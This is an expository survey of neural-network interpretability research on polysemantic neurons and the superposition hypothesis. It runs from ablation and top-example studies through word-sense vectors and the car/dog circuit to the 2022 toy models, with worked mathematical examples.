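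If neurons are the wrong units, directions are the obvious alternative. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which fits reasonably well with both earlier results. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a direction whose optimised image was a black and white mosaic. But they wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

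### Choosing a direction for a known concept

One way to choose a direction is to start from a concept and learn the weights from labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this in *Net2Vec*, using the same image collection as Bau and colleagues. For each concept, they learned a weight for every neuron in a layer of AlexNet so that the weighted sum would predict where the concept appears in an image, or whether it appears at all. They then compared the weighted sum with the best single neuron on images not used in training.

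In the last convolutional layer, the combination of neurons located 76% of concepts at least as well as the best single neuron did, and detected whether a concept was present at least as well for 88%. Most of the other 12% had very few training examples. Performance at locating concepts often peaked with only a few neurons, 8 for materials and parts of objects and 16 for whole objects, though colours took 128.

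Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of the neurons in the first layer were each the best available match for at least 20 concepts. This doesn't show that those neurons are polysemantic, because the concepts may be related. In the last layer, for example, neuron 66 responded to sheep, cows and horses, and seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal.

They backed up these results with a counting argument. A complex scene may involve far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so the network must represent at least some of them with combinations of neurons. These combinations could be superposition, but they could equally be composition, as in the code with separate units for colour and shape. The learned weights also show only that a researcher can read information about sheep along some direction in a layer, and later layers may never use that direction.

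### Deleting neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, left top images aside and asked whether neurons with clear preferences matter more to the network than others. They measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class of image by

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) ÷ (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μᵣₑₛₜ its average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Then they fixed one neuron at a time at zero and measured how much worse the network did.

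In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by deleting it, with a correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less damage, though this came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger set of photographs, selective neurons were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on interpreting highly selective neurons, or on generating the images that most activate them, may be misleading.

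They also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and the difference is large. With ten classes, a neuron for fur that responds equally to five kinds of animal scores only 0.38, even though it has one clear meaning, while a neuron that responds equally to two unrelated classes scores 0.8.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that single neurons do matter, but for particular classes. Deleting one can reduce accuracy on those classes while raising it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Neurons were also more specialised in this sense than randomly rotated directions. However, deleting a meaningful neuron does little harm if other neurons carry the same information, and Leavitt and Morcos suggest in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that reliance on single deletions may explain why studies disagreed.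 Timing also matters, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that deleting class-selective neurons does more damage early in training than later. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a neuron has one meaning or several.

### Neurons as logical formulas

A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things may be detecting something the labels don't name. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to distinguish such neurons from those that detect several unrelated things. They extended the method of Bau and colleagues from single labels to formulas that combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, and applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Their search started with single concepts, added one concept at a time, and kept the ten best formulas at each step.

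Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but its formula also includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts, and excludes football fields. The neuron therefore seems to detect sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. Fifty of the other 88 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Ten detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated but whose images share a visual property. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails. Someone who read only the formulas might have counted 68 polysemantic neurons instead of 40. Any such count depends on how hard the investigator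 looks for a common property, and some of the 40 may have one that nobody spotted.

These mixtures can change a network's output. In one network, a neuron that counts as evidence for "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit didn't have this effect on other networks, which suggests that the mixture was an accident of that one network.

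Even the longer formulas leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained because they cover only its highest activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. The search can also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes. "Cat OR fox OR car" would describe 4e:55 quite well, but it would not explain why training made one neuron respond to all three. Olah and colleagues proposed a reason in 2020, after following a car neuron into the next layer.

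### Several patterns for each neuron in a language model

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) looked for meanings in the neurons of a language model's feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights and apply a ReLU to each neuron. In their account, each neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its incoming weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its outgoing weights are a value that makes certain next words more likely.

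"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled ten neurons from each of the 16 layers of a model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one of these patterns.

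The 3.6 patterns recorded for the average neuron aren't necessarily unrelated meanings. Nearly all the texts for one neuron in layer 5 end in the word "press", which the annotator recorded as one pattern, with news and the press as a second. The texts mention pressing buttons, talking to the press and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what the texts mean, although it responds quite consistently to the spelling. Shallow patterns like this dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics such as television shows were more common from layer 10 onwards.

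Geva and colleagues did not see it as an obstacle that one neuron responds to several patterns, since the model combines many neurons anyway. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every individual neuron. Some researchers still defend these neurons as interpretable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the directions that sparse autoencoders, a newer method, find.

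### The trouble with top examples

The students who annotated those texts saw only texts that activate neurons, so there was no way to tell whether random directions would have looked just as meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, made that comparison on BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how they had chosen each set:

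| How they chose the ten sentences | Sets | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along one random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences about events on particular dates. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking out things like a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

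Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Third, people are good at seeing patterns: one annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

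The result is consistent with the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues. BERT's 768 "neurons" are the coordinates of its final output, which are not obviously a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

The result weakens evidence from top examples in general, in two opposite ways. A neuron with several meanings can look monosemantic if the dataset contains only one of them. But a neuron whose top examples change from one dataset to another need not represent several features. A random direction that the network never uses would behave the same way, so the 2.5 patterns per neuron are not a count of features.

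Top examples are also extreme cases of what activates a neuron. The Wikipedia text that Geva and colleagues searched has over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a neuron's top 25 texts correspond to about one token in four million, although the average neuron was active on at least a tenth of the tokens. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi had already objected to showing only top examples. In many pictures of dogs, the best single neuron for dogs never reached the activation threshold, so they proposed showing examples from the whole range of scores. The 2023 attempt to automatically explain every neuron in GPT-2 also started from the texts that activate each neuron most.

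The rotation experiment is stronger evidence, because it has random directions as a baseline and people had labelled the concepts in advance, though it too considers only the top 0.5% of activations. The igloo example is good evidence of a different kind, because Mu and Andreas used the mixture to predict how changing a picture would affect the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. They did so by checking whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's axis. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but chance alone would produce almost none. So some directions in BERT keep a meaning across very different texts, but lists of top sentences are a poor way to find them.

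## The view that networks pack in more features than they have neurons

By 2020, researchers had reported many neurons that respond to unrelated things, but had said little about why training would produce them. According to the superposition hypothesis, training produces such neurons because a network that shares neurons among features can represent more features and so perform better. The name "superposition" and some of the mathematics came from work on word vectors, where there are no neurons to interpret.

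### Word senses that add up

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, yet a standard set of word vectors has only one vector for all three. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have if each had its own spelling:

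v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

Each α is the share of the word's occurrences with that sense. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition" inside the word's vector.

Their derivation assumes a simple model of how text arises. Each short stretch of text has a topic, which is a random vector c, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to appear there:

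P(word w, given topic c) ∝ exp(c · v(w))

From this they proved that a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, and that the same transformation works for every word. The weighted sum follows from this result. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and 30% are about sports matches, the average vector of the words around it is a 70:30 mixture of the averages for the two senses, and a linear transformation preserves those proportions.

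Real text doesn't come from such a model, so Arora and colleagues tested the result. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. Each invented word had two known senses, so the formula could be used to predict its vector. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

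They also tested real ambiguous words. They turned the dictionary entry for each sense into a vector and measured how close the word's own vector came to some combination of its sense vectors. The average was between 0.72 and 0.76 on the same scale, which is a strong result because a random vector in 300 dimensions would score about 0.1 against three sense vectors. But the comparison doesn't test the weights, because any combination of the senses would have counted.

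A word's vector alone doesn't reveal its senses, since it can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a shared set of directions, which they called atoms of discourse, that would let them write every word's vector as a sum of at most five. They found the atoms with sparse coding, and settled on about 2,000 for 300-dimensional vectors. Four of the atoms for "tie" were near "trousers" and "blouse"; "league" and "championship"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; and "wires" and "cables", while a fifth, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake.

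These atoms outnumber the dimensions by almost seven to one. The number was partly the researchers' choice, which they based on the fact that a large fraction of the atoms came out nearly the same when they repeated the search from different starting points.

The stock of atoms suggests that a space can hold more meaningful directions than it has dimensions, but the formula for "tie" does not. The senses of "tie" add up because they share a spelling, and they would do so even if the vectors had a million dimensions. Their sum is also the same in every sentence, whereas the features present in a layer of a network change with the input. Svozil (2025) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that the formula summarises the word's use across a whole body of text and can't identify the sense of any one occurrence. Svozil adds that, despite the name, none of this is superposition in the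 quantum sense.

### From words to faces and captions

Gabriel Goh's essay *Decoding The Thought Vector*, which was online by October 2017, extended the idea to networks that compress an image into a short vector and then produce an output from it. Geoffrey Hinton had called such vectors "thought vectors". Other researchers had already found that some directions in them have meaning. For example, averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gives a "smile vector", and adding it to another face's vector makes the face in the output smile.

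Goh conjectured that a thought vector is just the sum of a few such directions. The vector for a photograph might be "man" plus "short hair" plus "sunglasses". He compared this to a tagging system, in which each image gets a handful of tags from a long list.

The tags can be recovered from the total if their directions are perpendicular, because the dot product of the total with each direction gives that tag's strength exactly. This would not work with single numbers, since a total of 10 could be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. Goh added, in a passage headed "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", that there can be more tags than the vector has entries if each image has only a few tags.

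Goh used the same kind of search as Arora and colleagues on a network that reconstructs faces and on one that writes captions. In the face network, he found directions for the angle of the head, facial hair, lighting and expression. The captioning network described a picture of a keyboard with some Lego figures as a group of computer equipment, but its thought vector seemed to contain something the caption left out. The vector broke down into a direction for keyboards and one for skateboarders, which Goh took to be the Lego figures.

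These examples are striking, but Goh judged them by eye and didn't compare them with random directions, which the work on BERT later showed to be a serious weakness. He also left open whether the structure came from the data, the architecture or training, and whether sparse sums were the true form of the representation or only an approximation.

### A car among the dogs

Goh also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced the car neuron built from window and wheel detectors. Olah and colleagues found this neuron in mixed4c, a layer in the second half of InceptionV1. As far as they could tell, it responds only to cars. They expected the next layer to contain another pure car detector, perhaps a more sophisticated one.

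Instead, the car neuron connects to several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs. InceptionV1 has many dog detectors because its task includes distinguishing more than a hundred breeds. The earlier notes on the network fit this account, since they place the first neurons with several unrelated meanings in layer 4d, directly after mixed4c.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". In InceptionV1, one layer had a neuron that detected only cars, and the next layer mixed its signal with others. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing did not come from difficulty telling them apart. They called this mixing superposition, and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and save the rest for more important tasks.

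Their explanation depends on cars and dogs seldom appearing together. A small made-up example shows why. Suppose that four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and that a car adds 0.5 to all four:

| Picture | The four neurons | Total for "car" (half the sum) | After subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two dogs of different breeds | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

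A neuron in the next layer that adds up the four neurons' activations with these weights, subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU will respond to a car but not to a single dog. A similar neuron can detect one breed by subtracting 0.5 from the activation of that breed's neuron, which removes the contribution of a car. Four neurons can therefore carry five features, but the car detector responds to two dogs of different breeds exactly as it does to a car.

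Spreading the car across more dog neurons makes it harder to confuse dogs with a car. A car of the same overall strength spread across 100 dog neurons adds only 0.1 to each, so ten breeds would have to appear at once to produce the same total as a car.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

In that larger example, the car's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of the 100 neuron axes, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. It is a 101st direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. Olah and colleagues note in a footnote that a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones.

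Two directions of length 1 are almost perpendicular, at tolerance ε, if their dot product is between −ε and ε. When ε = 0, a space of n dimensions can hold at most n such directions, because perpendicular directions are independent and the space has only n independent directions. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1, however, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

The proof, which Svozil sets out, is to choose directions at random and show that they are unlikely to overlap much. Here is a version with explicit numbers. Make each direction a list of n entries, and flip a coin to decide whether each entry is +1/√n or −1/√n. In the dot product of two such lists, about half the terms are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. The probability that the result falls outside the tolerance is at most 2·exp(−ε²n/2). It follows that a space of n dimensions has room for at least

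exp(ε²n/4)

nearly perpendicular directions, rounded down to a whole number.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this is exp(10), or about 22,000 directions, all at least 78 degrees apart. They form about 243 million pairs, and each pair has a roughly 4 in a billion chance of overlapping too much. The expected number of bad pairs is just under one, so at least one set of coin flips must produce no bad pairs. Doubling the dimensions to 2,000 squares the number of directions, to about 485 million.

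The number of directions that fit depends heavily on the tolerance. At ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formula guarantees only 12, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular directions that exist anyway. This is only a lower bound, and the true maximum is unknown. Luisto's *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) estimates that between 1,000 and 100,000 directions can fit in practice at tolerance 0.1 in 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's vectors. The number grows exponentially with dimension, but the gain may be modest in a layer of ordinary size if the tolerance is strict.

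When there are more directions than dimensions, some pair of directions must overlap. With 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.03.

This is what the geometry allows, but a trained network may not make use of it. Luisto measured the overlaps between the vectors that language models use to represent tokens. The average was 0.27 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, whereas random directions would average about zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that the vectors in a real model are nearly perpendicular. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a token's vector is presumably a sum of many features, and tokens that share features should overlap.

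### Why rare features can share

Even if 22,000 directions fit in a layer, the layer can't use them all at once, because active features interfere with one another. For random directions in n dimensions, each active feature adds an error of about 1/√n to the readout of any other. The errors have different signs and partly cancel, so k other features of equal strength together produce an error of about

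√(k/n)

With n = 1,000, ten other active features give an error of 0.1, against a signal of 1. A hundred give 0.32, and a thousand give an error as large as the signal. The error grows with the number of features active at the same time, not with the total number of features.

This is an average over random directions, and Svozil stresses that the worst case is much worse. If every overlap is 0.2 and all the errors have the same sign, the errors from five other features add up to the size of the signal.

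Small errors can be harmless, because a later neuron can subtract a threshold and ignore whatever falls below it, as in the car example. The serious errors then come from features occurring together, which becomes rare very quickly as features become sparser. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, in which two features share a single number. One adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. This encoding fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero.

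Suppose each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. If the network uses the number for one feature and ignores the other, it misses the second feature on 1% of inputs. If the two features share the number, the network makes mistakes only when both are present, which happens on 0.01% of inputs, although it then misses both. Counting each missed feature as one error, sharing reduces errors by a factor of 50. If each feature were present on more than half of inputs, sharing would increase errors.

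If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, as Olah and colleagues supposed, their features should share neurons even more easily than independent features would. Sharing also works better if at least one of the features is unimportant, because a mistake about it then does little harm to the network's performance.

Sparsity also limits how many features can fit. Recovering any k active features out of N takes roughly k·log(N/k) dimensions, according to results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If k stays fixed, N can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active on a fixed fraction of inputs, adding features also means more are active at once. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, by a factor that depends on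 how rare the features are. By their formula, features active on 0.1% of inputs leave room for nearly seven times as many as features active on 1%. The exponential figure is therefore a poor guide to a real layer's capacity, but a layer could still hold many more features than it has neurons if the features are rare enough.

### The evidence in 2020

In 2020, the argument for superposition was more convincing than the evidence. The mathematics showed that a network could gain from sharing neurons, and work on word vectors suggested that a space can contain more meaningful directions than dimensions. The main evidence from neurons in a trained network was the car circuit, and the people who discovered it had also interpreted it. Olah and colleagues called their broader claims about features and circuits deliberately speculative. They did not count the features in either layer, so nobody knew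 whether there were more features than neurons. They also gave no figures for how often cars and dogs appear together.

The circuit is good evidence against the idea that the network failed to separate cars from dogs, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, mixing them does little harm, so training would probably not undo it, whether it arose from a shortage of neurons or by accident.

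Features that share a neuron, such as cat faces and car fronts in neuron 4e:55, rarely occur together, but this is also only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Most features are absent from most pictures, so most pairs chosen at random would rarely occur together either. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to check whether features sharing a neuron occur together less often than random pairs do.

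A more direct test would be to change the number of neurons and see whether they mix features more or less. Bau and colleagues detected more concepts after widening a layer of AlexNet, as one would expect if neurons had been scarce, but they counted the concepts that had a detector, not the neurons with several meanings.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work that unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. It was hard to demonstrate mainly because nobody had a list of the features in a trained network.

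## The toy models of 2022

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues published experiments on networks that were small enough to inspect completely. To solve the problem of the missing list of features, they trained the networks on artificial data with features they had chosen. They could then count how many of these features a trained network represented and see which directions it used for them.

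### The set-up

Each input is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity. Otherwise its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments the features are independent. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how heavily errors in that feature count during training. For a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, a floppy ear would have a high importance and many other features a low one.

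The network compresses the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the middle layer, so h is a sum of directions scaled by the strengths of the features. To rebuild feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the weighted squared error added up over features and inputs:

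L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The length of Wᵢ is about 1 if the network represents feature i and about 0 if it ignores the feature. For an ignored feature, the best possible output is the feature's average strength, which the bias can supply.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

### More features than dimensions

In the first experiment, 20 features had to pass through five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. The linear model always represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when no feature was ever zero. When the features were sparser, meaning more often zero, the network represented more than five of them, in overlapping directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, while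 the most important ones each kept their own until the features became very sparse. An experiment with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave the same pattern.

One toy model had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented two of them at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped only the least important feature. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

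The toy models demonstrated superposition unambiguously, which earlier work had not done. Their features were known in advance, so no one had to infer them from the images that most activated a neuron. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) repeated the experiment and found 16 or 17 features in five dimensions, and between 41 and 46 in 20 dimensions.

### Feature benefit and interference

The loss of the linear model shows why it gains nothing from sharing. Up to constants, it is

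L ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum is the cost of interference.

With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, keeping only the first feature, W = [1, 0], gives a loss of 1 + 0 = 1. Storing both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], gives 0 + 2 = 2, because each feature interferes with the other. Shortening both directions to 0.71 lowers the loss to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as keeping one feature. Shi and colleagues show that for n equally important features in m dimensions, the loss of any such linear readout is at least n − m, in the same units. A network can reach that minimum by giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest.

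The ReLU changes the second sum. If features are very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. For an input with one feature at strength 1, the loss becomes

L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the ReLU removes the negative interference, so both sums are now zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The bias weakens the true signal too, so the directions in the pentagon are a little longer than 1 to compensate.

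The network therefore pays for sharing mainly on inputs with several active features.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand from these assumptions. In it, two features of importance 1 share one dimension, and each is present with probability p = 1 − S.

One solution keeps the first feature and always outputs the average of the second. The first feature then costs nothing, and the second costs its variance. Its average is p/2 and its average square is p/3, so the cost is

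p/3 − p²/4

The other solution stores both features as W = [1, −1] with zero bias. As in the earlier case of two features that share a single number, errors arise only when both are present. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.3, the middle layer contains 0.5, so the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.3. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, so the two errors cost 1/3 on average whenever both features are present. That happens with probability p², and the cost is

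p²/3

| Probability that a feature is present | Cost of keeping one feature | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The two solutions have equal loss at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, sharing has the lower loss, by a factor of about nine at p = 0.1. This calculation compares only these two solutions, and training could find others.

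Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is I times as important as the first, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and the best alternative is to drop the less important feature. At p = 0.5, sharing gives the lower loss only if the second feature is between 0.67 and 1.5 times as important as the first. At p = 0.1, that range widens to between 0.06 and 17.5 times.

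### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped this case by training networks to represent two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions. In one, the network represents only the first feature; in another, it represents only the second; and in the third, which widens as features become sparser, it represents both, in opposite directions.

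Elhage and colleagues compared the map with a theoretical one, which they made by calculating the loss of W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1] and picking the lowest. The two maps broadly agree. The researchers describe the borders as phase changes, by analogy with ice and water. Each solution has its own loss curve, and the best solution switches abruptly where two curves cross.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind found a further solution, which he described in a comment published with the paper. He calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features are dense and important, the best weights can have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.71. The network then outputs the average of the two features for each of them, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues had not realised that this could happen with uncorrelated features.

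Under the assumptions of the worked example, this solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and predicting the other's average. This is lower than the loss from using opposite directions when p is above 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly with sparsity, so some borders are less abrupt than they appear on the theoretical map. This explains a blurry area in the trained map.

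### Fractions of a dimension

Networks with more features share dimensions in other ways besides opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features represented. As sparsity increased, this ratio stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges, rather than falling steadily. At 1/2, the features formed opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

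To see how much room each feature had, they defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. For three directions at 120 degrees, each overlap is −1/2, so Dᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape:

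| Shape formed by the directions | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. If all represented features have directions of length 1 and the biases are zero, reducing interference on inputs with one feature similarly means spreading points over a sphere.

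A 30-dimensional layer contains many such shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only with others in the same shape. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a pair pointing in opposite directions. The three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two in the pair each have 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5.

The shapes change when the features differ. In one experiment, five features that were each present on 5% of inputs formed a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

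Correlations between features also affected how the networks arranged them. Features that always occurred together were put in perpendicular directions if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the network merged them and represented only their sum. Features that never occurred together were put in opposite directions. This supports the 2020 suggestion that cars and dogs can share neurons because they seldom appear in the same picture, but the evidence comes only from networks where the researchers had set the correlations.

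More recent papers extended these results. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* trained ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle that reflected the correlations. Starting at six dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, and at 12 each feature had its own dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full representation, in which it drops none. A layer can therefore show superposition without representing every useful feature.

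### From directions to neurons

These networks have no ReLU on their middle layer, so that layer has no privileged basis and, strictly speaking, no neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there to study polysemantic neurons.

They gave this version ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present on at least half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. At 20% to 50%, three neurons still represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At 4% or less, each feature activated a different pair of neurons, so the ten features used all ten possible pairs.

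Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this experiment. Copying numbers doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer, and if that layer has biases, training will raise them until the ReLU never has any effect. The researchers therefore turned to a task that requires the ReLU.

### Computing with shared neurons

In the new task, each feature is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value. A pair of neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because

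|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no two features share a neuron. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before.

When features were present on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and responded to the less important features, while the others still responded to one feature each. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the networks were computing approximate absolute values for more features than they had neurons. Networks can therefore use superposition to compute as well as to store information. It is harder to say how much extra computation superposition allows, because changing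 the sparsity changes the task, so the losses at different levels of sparsity can't be compared.

Many polysemantic neurons in these networks had one large weight and several small ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from one feature, and the others would show up only in its weaker activations. This is another reason to distrust lists of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Researchers had described neurons in language models in similar terms.

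One network shared neurons unevenly between features. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and feeds the first feature's output with weight ½ and the second's with weight 2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, its activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and only a false ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on the second output. Another neuron, which is active when x₁ is positive, has a large negative weight to that output. This pushes the false signal below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

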